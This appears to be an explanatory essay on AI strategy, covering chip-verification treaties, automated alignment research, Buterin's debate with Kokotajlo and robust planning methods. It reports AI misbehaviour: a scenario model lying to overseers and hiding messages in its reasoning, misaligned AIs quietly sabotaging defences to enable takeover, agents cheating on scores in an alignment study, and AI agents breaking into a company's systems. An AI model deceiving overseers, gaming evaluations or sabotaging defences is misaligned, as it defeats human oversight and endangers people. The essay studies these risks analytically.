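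The plan assumes that a country hides the other 1.5 per cent and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion because it would have so little computing power. In a comment on Mowshowitz's survey, a member of the AI 2040 team writes that a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. The team gives it about a 10 per cent chance of matching the best human experts before 2040 without anyone noticing.

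The same comment gives a chance of about 50 per cent that the deal collapses or badly degrades by then. On the team's figures, a failing deal is therefore a much bigger danger than a hidden project. Better tracing would help with a hidden project but do little to keep the deal from failing, unless governments would otherwise abandon it because they suspect cheating.

The 98.5 per cent figure deserves some suspicion, because outsiders are currently very bad at counting chips in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. (The unit compares other chips with Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.) The middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, but indictments and news investigations account for only about 300,000.

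A sales record shows who first bought a chip, but a smuggled chip has usually changed hands since. Under Plan A, though, the Chinese government would help find the chips, and unlike American analysts, it can search Chinese data centres. Epoch AI's estimate therefore doesn't rule out reaching 98.5 per cent, but it does show that closing the remaining gap could depend heavily on China's honesty, which the inspections are supposed to check.

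The size of that gap matters a great deal. If investigators found only 90 per cent of the chips, a hidden project could have nearly seven times as much computing power. Davidson used a relationship in which tenfold computing power gives fivefold speed. If that also held for a hidden project's earlier research, which is a big assumption, the project would go nearly four times faster and take a little over three years instead of twelve.

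Hidden chips may also wear out. A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post suggests that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, and if all new chips go to monitored sites, a secret project that needs more than a decade would lose much of its hardware before it finished.

### An agreement that needs less technology

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a treaty that they think would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They think developers are not on track to align superintelligence, and that even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction is unacceptable. They therefore want to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using current AI systems.

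The US and China would lead the proposed treaty, which aims to cover every country. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is very strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much.

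Under the plan, nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

*Chip Use Verification*, from the website of the pro-halt book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a draft article for a treaty that could start without network taps. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves would come later. The article gives the treaty's own agency the job of developing better tools. Those tools would be needed only after signing, so a delay in developing them wouldn't prevent the treaty from starting.

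The chip limit and the training limits fit together fairly well. An H100 might manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 16 of them would do about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. They would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, where the ban applies, so it would be hard to break the ban with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. But they could reach 10²², where approval becomes compulsory, in 18 days, so an unmonitored cluster could carry out runs that are supposed to need approval.

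The claim that the treaty would work today is plausible for its first few years, because checking that large training runs have stopped is much easier than supervising runs that continue. But stopping them requires larger political concessions. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean forgoing useful new AI, ending America's lead and risking the exposure of sensitive information, and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

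The halt would also weaken as algorithms improved, because a fixed limit on computation would permit increasingly dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research that advances towards superintelligence. A few researchers may be able to do this work without the thousands of chips and the electricity that a large data centre needs, so enforcing the ban would have to rely on whistleblowers and the law as well as on counting chips.

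AI 2040, by contrast, lets AI become more capable under supervision, so it needs sophisticated monitoring early, but it is meant to finish before better chips and algorithms make hidden projects easy. A government choosing between the two plans has to judge whether it is more likely to build good monitoring within a few years or to maintain a strict ban for decades.

### Progress by 2026

Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes work at two companies. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is using a rack of Nvidia H200 chips to build a pilot that combines network taps with a system that reruns a sample of the computation. It is also working on wiping chips' memory and analysing their power use. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to servers inside a research cluster and invited a government-funded team to attack it. The attackers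 control the test plan and publish the results, including the failures.

Lucid's arrangement is especially useful for the timing test. A device used to verify a treaty has to work even when a government is trying to defeat it, and a demonstration by its builders shows only that it works when nobody interferes. Engineers have to do more development after each successful attack, so a realistic schedule has to include several rounds of attack and repair.

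Other signs of progress are less encouraging. *Fides*, an open-source project building a test version of the taps, reports how Amodo graded the 17 engineering tasks its approach needs. Only four were active, while six had not started and seven were not on track. (The summary also lists memory wiping as uncertain, which makes 18, so one of the counts must be wrong.) If a plan needed 17 independent tasks and each had a 95 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance of all 17 finishing on time would be only 42 per cent.

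A shortage of people seems to be a bigger obstacle than money. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising their interview with Kokotajlo, put the cost of the first verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and say it would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. These costs are small compared with what companies spend on the data centres. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on what to build, attended by about 40 people from companies, universities and non-profits.

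According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. If a serious programme to develop these tools began at the end of 2026 and took two years, it would finish in time for a deal in mid-2029. If it took five years, it would finish at the end of 2031, nearly two years after companies in AI 2040 resume training.

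### If the tools are late

The simplest fallback is to prolong the pause. Inspectors can visit large data centres and confirm that they are shut down or only serving existing models, while engineers finish the equipment for supervising new training. AI 2040 could allow for this, since it describes the restart date as flexible. But a longer pause gives companies and voters less in return for waiting, which is the objection AI 2040 raises to a complete halt.

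Governments could also limit things that are easier to count. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader proposes tight limits on the supply of computing power, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Another suggests dismantling the supply chain for advanced chips, including the factories and their equipment. That reader estimates that rebuilding it would take 10 to 20 years, and trusts governments to control physical objects much more than algorithms.

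One of the plan's authors replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries about hidden projects. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner little advantage in a world full of powerful AI, but it might be decisive in a world that had given up AI. The reader answers that a secret AI system in such a world would have no army of robots to take over, and that spies would probably find it. The reader is right that chip factories are easier to inspect than research. But destroying them would be very hard to reverse, and a government would want to be sure of the danger first.

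A government can also start at home, where it can carry out inspections without a rival's permission. Kokotajlo now favours this version of the plan. He suggests, among other things, reserving 80 per cent of computing power for customers and leaving 20 per cent for research. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

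This fallback may not provide enough time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even the shortest estimate for data-centre monitoring is twice that. Domestic rules could still help, because American companies would have to install and test the equipment before any foreign inspector arrived, leaving less installation to do during the critical years.

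Even if verification equipment is ready on time, people may ignore the evidence it produces. Algorism's *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay that its author drafted with AI systems, notes that somebody must decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project. In AI 2040's own accounts of failure, the monitoring often works, but regulators defer to companies or leaders explain the warnings away. A plan should therefore allow time for governments to investigate and respond, as well as for engineers to build the equipment.

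An author can test this by writing a branch in which the verification programme fails. Suppose the programme starts in 2027, but in early 2029 a team of attackers defeats the taps and the engineers ask for two more years. The American president then has to decide whether to sign a deal that relies on human inspectors, and China has to decide whether to let them in. If the author can't find a believable reason for both to say yes, the plan depends on the engineers finishing on time.

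## What if the defence depends on advanced AI itself?

Engineers can start building treaty-verification equipment now, because it doesn't require AI more capable than today's. Other plans depend on advanced AI for defence, and that AI may arrive no earlier than the AI that creates the danger. A scenario writer can't fix such a plan by starting the programme a few years earlier in the story, because the AI it needs won't exist yet.

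Suppose one new model makes both an attack and the defence against it possible. Attackers can use the model at once, but defenders still have to develop and install something, so they will be late by however long that takes. The scenario writer therefore has to explain what delays the attack. The company that made the model might give defenders access first, or a weaker and safer model could be good enough for the defence.

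The length of the delay depends on what defenders have to build and who has to install it:

| Defence | What must exist | Who must install it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doing alignment research | A system that can find a reliable training method and will report it honestly | The company training the next model | Checking the results while rivals keep going |
| AI finding and fixing software flaws | A model that finds flaws and writes working fixes | Software makers, then everyone who runs the software | Testing, old equipment and a shortage of technical staff |
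| AI-aided protection against pandemics | Sensors, air filters, germ-killing lamps and quickly designed vaccines | Building owners, health services and governments | Manufacturing, money and building work |

Dependence on advanced AI is hardest to avoid in alignment research. A system that can speed up alignment research can probably also speed up the research that makes AI more capable, so a company may have to rely on a system before it knows how to make that system trustworthy. In software, the skill of finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and a lot depends on who gets to use it first. Some pandemic protection doesn't need advanced AI, because air filters already work. AI might make them cheaper, but a government that waits for lower prices delays protection unnecessarily.

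### Safer models within months

The slowdown ending of AI 2027 relies on AI doing alignment research on a very tight schedule. OpenBrain goes from a system that lies to its overseers to an aligned, superhuman one in about four months. After the committee's vote in October 2027, OpenBrain finishes Safer-1 by November, but that model is still misaligned. Safer-2, which follows in January 2028, is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. By February OpenBrain has Safer-3, which is better than top human experts at nearly every intellectual task.

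*OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* reproduces the plan behind the story. Under the plan, AI systems do most of the thinking and all of the coding, which would take hundreds of top human researchers many years. With Safer-1's twentyfold speed-up, two months might equal 40 months of ordinary research. But that assumes alignment research speeds up as much as other research, and the plan also requires people to read the experiment reports and argue about them, which they can't do 20 times faster.

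OpenBrain also uses Agent-4 to help train its replacement, Safer-1, even though the researchers suspect Agent-4 of working against them. They use it because AI research now moves too fast for people working without AI. As precautions, the team removes the internal memory that people can't read, rewords the model's reasoning to disrupt hidden messages, and has separate copies plan, explain and carry out large tasks.

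The schedule matters because OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down. By December the Chinese company DeepCent has systems of similar ability, and OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because it has five times as much computing power. If finding Safer-2's training method had taken a year, OpenBrain would have spent that year either falling behind or using systems it didn't trust. The slowdown ending shows what a successful rescue might look like, but it had to assume how hard the research problem would be.

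### Can AI do alignment research yet?

The best evidence so far is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs (sycophancy), and obeying disguised harmful requests.

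Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent studied earlier research and wrote up a method before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and shared the score with the other agents. Before each run, another copy of Claude read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

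Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five public benchmarks by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. A method that raised a score from 40 to 70 out of 100 would close half the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

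The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. For deception it was 82 per cent. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They proposed ideas for seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents could test about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result.

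A smaller experiment comes closer to the circular problem. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 to its 158 on an index of general ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Sonnet 5 also worked directly to improve results on the kind of audit that produced the final score.

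The researchers found 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods. In most of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from these cases. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning, and warns that future models may not.

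The study's main limit is that every behaviour already had a test, whereas nobody in AI 2027 has a benchmark for what Agent-4 is hiding. Anthropic had already concluded, after an earlier experiment described in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that the bottleneck was moving from finding and testing ideas to designing good tests. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

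*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, gives reasons to expect more trouble where no good test exists. Training rewards AI systems for work that reviewers approve, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that don't look like human ones, or rely on arguments that people can't evaluate. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same mistakes, so having several check the same work may add little.

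People may struggle to supervise even current agents. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three sets of experiments at Arcadia Impact, in which each run produced a couple of hundred batches of proposed code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who read them often misunderstood what had happened. OpenBrain's staff would have to do this kind of reading much faster.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* makes a more hopeful argument. Companies could start by automating experiments whose results people can check, and use them to develop better ways of evaluating AI work and detecting deception. They could then trust AI with somewhat harder problems. Chen and colleagues' results make the first step believable. A scenario that relies on the later steps should specify how long each one takes and what the company does if an evaluation method stops working halfway.

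### Buterin's objection to AI 2027

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that the AI in the scenario's race ending wipes out humanity much too easily. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he adds, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

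Buterin thinks a war fought with AI-designed diseases would be extremely dangerous even with defences, but unlikely to wipe out humanity as neatly as the scenario describes. He prefers protecting possible victims to hunting down attackers, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that nobody trustworthy controls the second-strongest AI. In his scenario, OpenBrain and DeepCent absorb or crush their rivals during 2028, and both companies' systems are misaligned. These systems invent remarkable technology, but the same systems would design the air filters. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski, adds that they could quietly fail to produce any defence that would stop a takeover, or produce a poor version.

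This is the best reply to Buterin because it starts from the premise that defensive technology would improve. It also narrows the disagreement to whether people would notice the sabotage. Tom Davidson suggests asking the AI for the 50 most promising defences and having human experts draw up a separate list. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo expects the AI to fund plenty of impressive projects and neglect the few that matter, leaving a handful of suspicious employees unable to convince anyone. When another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that pressure from the whole company would be harder to resist, Kokotajlo agreed that a company that already distrusted its AI would be in a different situation.

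Davidson's test takes little effort, and any plan that relies on AI-built defences should probably include something like it. Somebody has to run it early, while the company is still willing to act on a bad result.

The two sides also disagree about how much a lead matters. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Buterin explained that a leader's relative advantage stays the same if every AI system grows exponentially, but widens if the growth rate rises. As an invented example, suppose the defenders' AI is always six months behind. If ability doubles every six months, the leader's AI is always twice as capable as theirs. If the doubling time shrinks to three months, it is four times as capable, and at a month and a half, sixteen times.

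Kokotajlo fears that six months would be too far behind. Davidson thinks the gap might matter little, because both a takeover and a building programme would take years. Davidson's view seems more plausible for air filters, which would still work against an airborne disease designed by a cleverer system. Kokotajlo's seems more plausible for hacking and persuasion, where the stronger system can look for a method the weaker one hasn't considered.

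Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, with one page on defences that people could start building today, one on the point where events diverge from AI 2027, and up to three on how the misaligned systems fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the defensive tools. They might be impossible to build before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. He also accepted that slower AI progress would leave more room for defence.

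### Tool AI and defensive acceleration

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, has published two scenarios that try to fill in this kind of detail. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them for its *AI Pathways* project after interviewing experts, including Buterin. Each scenario has a timeline, and the institute worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to turn key milestones into questions for forecasters. It presents the scenarios as plausible under certain conditions and doesn't recommend either as the best future.

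In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems that assist people but can do little on their own. Scientists and doctors get many of the benefits expected from AGI, and society could strengthen its defences without building the system it is defending against. This works only if tools with limited independence are useful enough, and if companies and governments do without more independent systems even when those would make more money or win a war.

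Anthropic's study raises a difficulty for this pathway. Its agents chose their own methods and ran their own experiments for up to two days, so one of the most promising uses of AI for safety currently relies on the independence that Tool AI would limit. A supporter of Tool AI could reply that the agents had a fixed task, a small budget and a monitor that read their code. The scenario would then have to specify how much independence an AI can have and still count as a tool.

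The other pathway is "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. In this pathway, many separate groups develop protective technology and better ways for people to coordinate, without central direction. It assumes that these groups can get capable AI, that they will work on protection voluntarily, and that protection can roughly keep pace with attack.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, is a small example of a defender relying on AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, thinks this is overstated,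 because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Open models let defenders act without anyone's permission, but attackers can download the same models and remove their safeguards. Defensive acceleration therefore works best where defenders can install their protection before those models are released.

### How long is the defenders' head start?

A company with a powerful closed model can let defenders use it to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model gives attackers the same ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls this interval "preparation time".

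In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, AISI estimated that the lag in hacking skills was four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

As an illustration, suppose that a closed model with a dangerous new ability appears today, that rivals match it after four to seven months, and that defenders start work immediately. The lag comes from Epoch AI and AISI, and the lengths of the projects are invented:

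| Defensive project | Finished after | If rivals take 4 months | If rivals take 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fix that installs automatically | 2 months | 2 months early | 5 months early |
| Same fix, plus 6 months to install it on old hospital equipment | 8 months | 4 months late | 1 month late |
| Air filters in public buildings | 24 months | 20 months late | 17 months late |

The software fix arrives in time only if it can be installed quickly. To be ready, the building programme would have had to begin 17 to 20 months before the dangerous model appeared, so it can't depend on that model's help and has to use technology that already exists.

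The lag is uncertain. An October 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for hacking skills, towards the top of AISI's range. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If a measured lag of four months were really nearly eight, the hospital fix would be finished about when rivals caught up, but the filters would still be about 16 months late. Planners can therefore be fairly confident that the filters would be late without knowing the exact lag.

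Defenders may also get less time than these figures imply. If a company kept its model private for three months before giving defenders access, the two-month fix would not be ready until the fifth month, which could be too late. The head start also protects only against people who have to wait for an open model. It doesn't help if someone steals the closed model, or if the closed model itself attacks, as it did at Hugging Face.

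### Planning with tools close to today's

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", a method that makes circular plans easier to spot. Someone using it assumes that transformative AI is built with methods much like today's and arrives in a world much like the present one, then asks how people should handle it.

Under this rule, an author can't solve a problem by having someone invent a tool halfway through the story. In a nearcast written in late 2026, OpenBrain could use AI agents to correct behaviours it already knows how to measure, as Chen and colleagues did. It couldn't use Safer-2's training method, because nobody has found it. Hospitals could use AI to look for software flaws, but they would still have their present equipment and staff. A plan that works under these conditions doesn't depend on a future breakthrough.

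The drawback of nearcasting is that the world may not stay close to the present. A nearcast from early 2024, when leading models could complete only software tasks lasting a few minutes, would probably have left out agents that carry out alignment experiments for two days, which existed by August 2026. People using the method can therefore reject a plan because it needs a tool that is about to appear, and they can also miss dangers from new kinds of AI.

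Nearcasting can also make slow defences look pointless. If dangerous AI arrives within a year, a two-year programme to filter the air in public buildings will finish too late, so a government that plans only for that scenario will not start one. If the danger then takes five years to arrive, the buildings will still have no filters, even though the government had time to install them.

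## How is a strategy compared across many scenarios?

A government deciding on air filters could choose whatever works best if dangerous AI arrives on the most likely date. It could instead look for a robust strategy, which gives acceptable results across many scenarios, even if another strategy would do better in the most likely one.

Planning for the most likely future works well when people agree on what is likely. Robert Lempert of RAND studies decisions made under "deep uncertainty", which he describes in *Scenarios Emergent!* (2017) as when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to results. AI strategy has both problems. Sarma and colleagues point out that even people with similar training, in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.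 People who all expect it soon still disagree about whether a treaty would help.

### Three strategies in three futures

Suppose a government can race to build superintelligence, negotiate a slowdown with its rivals, or build up defences such as computer security and pandemic protection. Its analysts score each strategy from 0 to 100 in three scenarios. AI progress is fast in two of them, but governments can verify an agreement in only one of those two. In the third, progress is slow. The scores in this example are invented.

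The number in brackets is the strategy's regret, which is the best score available in that scenario minus the strategy's own score. Where verification works, for example, racing scores 20 and a slowdown scores 80, so the regret from racing is 60.

| Strategy | Fast progress, verification works | Fast progress, no verification | Slow progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 (60) | 30 (10) | 70 (0) | 60 |
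| Negotiated slowdown | 80 (0) | 10 (30) | 50 (20) | 30 |
| Defensive build-up | 55 (25) | 40 (0) | 60 (10) | 25 |

A cautious government might choose the strategy whose largest regret is smallest, which is the defensive build-up, even though it scores highest in only one scenario. It is also the only strategy that scores at least 40 in every scenario. But if the government considered any score below 50 unacceptable, no strategy would be acceptable in all three.

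A government that trusts its forecasts can weight the scores by probability instead. Suppose it gives the first scenario a 60 per cent chance and the others 20 per cent each. The slowdown then has an expected score of 0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 60, against 53 for the build-up and 32 for the race. The slowdown therefore ranks first, even though it scores only 10 if verification fails.

The government may not need exact probabilities to choose between the slowdown and the build-up. If the last two scenarios are equally likely, the slowdown has the higher expected score whenever the first scenario's chance is above about 44 per cent. Two advisers who put that chance at 50 and 80 per cent don't need to settle their disagreement, because the slowdown scores higher on both estimates. They would need to settle it if their estimates were 30 and 60 per cent.

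Suppose the analysts think verification is hopeless and leave out the first scenario. The largest regret from racing falls from 60 to 10, and racing ties with the build-up, even though no score has changed. The choice of scenarios can therefore decide the result, and an adviser who favors a particular strategy may find it easier to argue about which futures to include than about the strategy itself.

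RAND's *A History of Thinking About the Future* calls any choice of a few scenarios "ultimately arbitrary". People also prefer stories that turn on one dramatic event, so they may leave out problems that build up slowly. Politics can also narrow the set. A United Nations climate panel used six computer models to produce 40 scenarios of future emissions, but it didn't aim to include any deeply unpleasant futures because its report needed consensus. A strategy that fails only in disasters would look robust when tested against such a set.

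Changing the list of strategies can also change the winner. Suppose an official adds a complete halt to AI development, which scores 95 where verification works, 0 where it doesn't, and 10 if progress is slow. Its largest regret is 60, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But the halt raises the best available score in the first scenario from 80 to 95. The build-up's largest regret rises to 40 while the slowdown's stays at 30, so the slowdown wins. This is a serious defect in the rule, because a hopeless option shouldn't affect the choice between two good ones. Analysts can check for both problems by removing each scenario and each strategy in turn and seeing whether the winner changes.

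### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making so that planners would depend less on a handful of scenarios. A computer calculates how a strategy would perform in many futures, often thousands. Analysts then search the results for the conditions in which the strategy fails, revise it to handle them, and test it again. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as making better decisions rather than better predictions.

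Computers help because people can follow only short chains of events in their heads. RAND cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than three key variables and six steps.

A very small version shows how the method works. Take a policy that requires AI companies to give hospitals and software makers early access to any model that is unusually good at hacking, so that they can fix flaws before open-weight models catch up. Suppose the result depends on three uncertain numbers:

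- Open-weight models take 4 to 12 months to catch up.
- Companies take 0 to 3 months to give defenders access.
- Defenders take 1 to 12 months to write the fixes and install them.

Counted in whole months, these ranges give 9 × 4 × 12 = 432 futures. The policy works if the wait for access plus the repair time is no longer than the time open-weight models take to catch up. It works in 234 of the futures and fails in 198.

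The analysts next look for what the failures have in common. When repairs take at least 7 months and open-weight models catch up within 8, the policy fails in 116 of 120 futures. Those 116 failures are 59 per cent of the total. Using only the repair condition covers 83 per cent of the failures, but also includes 52 futures where the policy works. Analysts have to balance covering more failures against including more futures where the policy works.

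Each condition is a scenario that the analysts discovered by searching, where a workshop would have had to think of it. A writer could turn the narrower one into a story about a hospital with old scanners in a year when open models improve quickly. The analysts can also test changes to the policy:

| Version of the policy | Futures in which it works |
|---|---|
| Original | 234 of 432 (54%) |
| Companies give access immediately | 288 of 432 (67%) |
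| Repairs never take more than 6 months | 314 of 432 (73%) |
| Both changes | 372 of 432 (86%) |

Faster repairs help more than faster access, so a government that can afford only one change should probably replace equipment that is slow to update. With both changes, the policy still fails in 60 futures, and in all of them open-weight models catch up within 4 or 5 months. Lags of 4 and 5 months are both within the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking skills, so officials should take these futures seriously.

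The percentages in the table count every combination equally, so they are not probabilities. An analyst could make the policy look much safer by extending the range of catch-up times to 24 months. The comparison between the versions is more useful than any single figure.

A serious analysis would include many more uncertainties and therefore many more assumptions. RAND's researchers demonstrated the approach on global sustainability, and Lempert applies it to climate change, where analysts have long experience with computer models of emissions and the economy. Nobody has a comparably tested model of how the Chinese government would respond to an American slowdown, or how voters would respond to mass unemployment, and running a doubtful model 10,000 times doesn't make it more accurate. In the small example, none of the 432 futures includes the theft of the closed model before defenders have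 finished.

The method therefore seems most useful in AI strategy for narrow questions with measurable parts, such as whether repairs can outpace attacks. For the broad choice between racing and slowing down, it may be useful mainly because it makes analysts write down what they believe about each actor.

### Assumption-based planning

Planners can look for weak points without a computer model by examining a plan's assumptions. RAND analysts led by James Dewar devised a way to do this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out five steps. Planners list the plan's important assumptions, identify the ones that could fail within the planning period, and then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for each.

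An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a major change in the plan. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption is failing or in danger of failing. A shaping action makes the failure less likely, and a hedging action prepares for it. Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of driving to a dinner date in an unreliable car. Having the car repaired is a shaping action, while asking a neighbour beforehand whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action.

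Applied to a treaty that slows AI development, the method might produce a list like this:

| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can find nearly all AI chips | Factory records show many more chips than inspectors have found | Register every new chip when it leaves the factory | Plan a joint response to a hidden project |
| Later presidents will keep the treaty | A leading candidate promises to withdraw | Win support from both parties before signing | Limit chip stocks so that a renewed race would start slowly |
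| Dangerous AI needs a large data centre | A small team matches a leading model with a hundredth of the computing power | Restrict publication of the most efficient training methods | Build defences that work without the treaty |

Finding the assumptions is hard because planners often don't know they are making them. For the Army, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 analysts and officers to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep and to work out the Army's new role by asking only ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Fourteen finished. Their questions, such as whether the United States was still the world's policeman, revealed which changes they thought could overturn the Army's plans. An official who woke in 2040 might ask whether a university could train a dangerous AI system, which would expose the third assumption in the table.

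Planners who end up with too many assumptions can drop the ones that seem least likely to fail, but Dewar and colleagues advise against doing this early. For example, Army planners had long assumed that the United States would keep large forces in Europe. That changed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which few planners would have picked as the most likely reason.

### Acting now or waiting for a warning

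No government can afford every shaping and hedging action at once. Dewar and colleagues offer a rule for deciding which can wait. If planners expect a warning that an assumption is failing, and expect it early enough to complete the action, they can wait for the warning. If they expect no warning, they can wait only if they could complete the action quickly after the failure. Otherwise they should consider starting now.

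In the treaty example, diplomats need a few months to write a joint response to a hidden project, but by the time inspectors find such a project it may be too late to start negotiating. The two governments should therefore agree on the response before they sign the treaty. Work on air filters and other physical defences should also start now, because they take years to put in place and a breakthrough in training methods could come without warning. Some preparations for a president's withdrawal from the treaty can probably wait until a serious candidate proposes it, because an election campaign gives months of notice.

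The rule depends on good signposts, which Dewar and colleagues say must be unambiguous and genuine. In their Army workshop, technological changes had fairly clear signposts, such as an enemy demonstrating a new weapon. Political changes were harder to signpost, and participants tried but failed to name one event that would show that the Army was losing its role in keeping global order.

Sometimes planners do find a clear political signpost. Shell was considering a gas platform in the North Atlantic that would lose much of its value if better relations with Moscow opened European markets to cheap Soviet gas. In Peter Schwartz's account, retold by Dewar and colleagues, Shell's planners listed people who might lead such an opening, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. Like other Shell stories,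 this is a success recalled after the fact.

AI partly reverses the Army's experience, because its technological signposts are easy to misread. Sarma and colleagues report that many AI tests stop distinguishing between the best models within about two years, and that the test questions may have been in the models' training data. Companies can also influence the results. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released, so a government relying on that ranking would have been tracking a model that the public couldn't download.

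A strategy that adapts does badly when it responds to a false signal. Suppose the government in the earlier example starts with the defensive build-up, pays for verification research, and switches to a slowdown if the equipment passes its tests. Because the government pays for both and switches late, this strategy scores 70 where verification works, 35 where it doesn't, and 55 if progress is slow. Its largest regret is 15, lower than that of any of the original three strategies, and with the earlier weights its expected score is 60, the same as the slowdown's. But if the equipment passes its tests and a cheating country can still defeat it, the government ends up in a slowdown without verification, and the strategy's score falls to 10 and its regret rises to 30.

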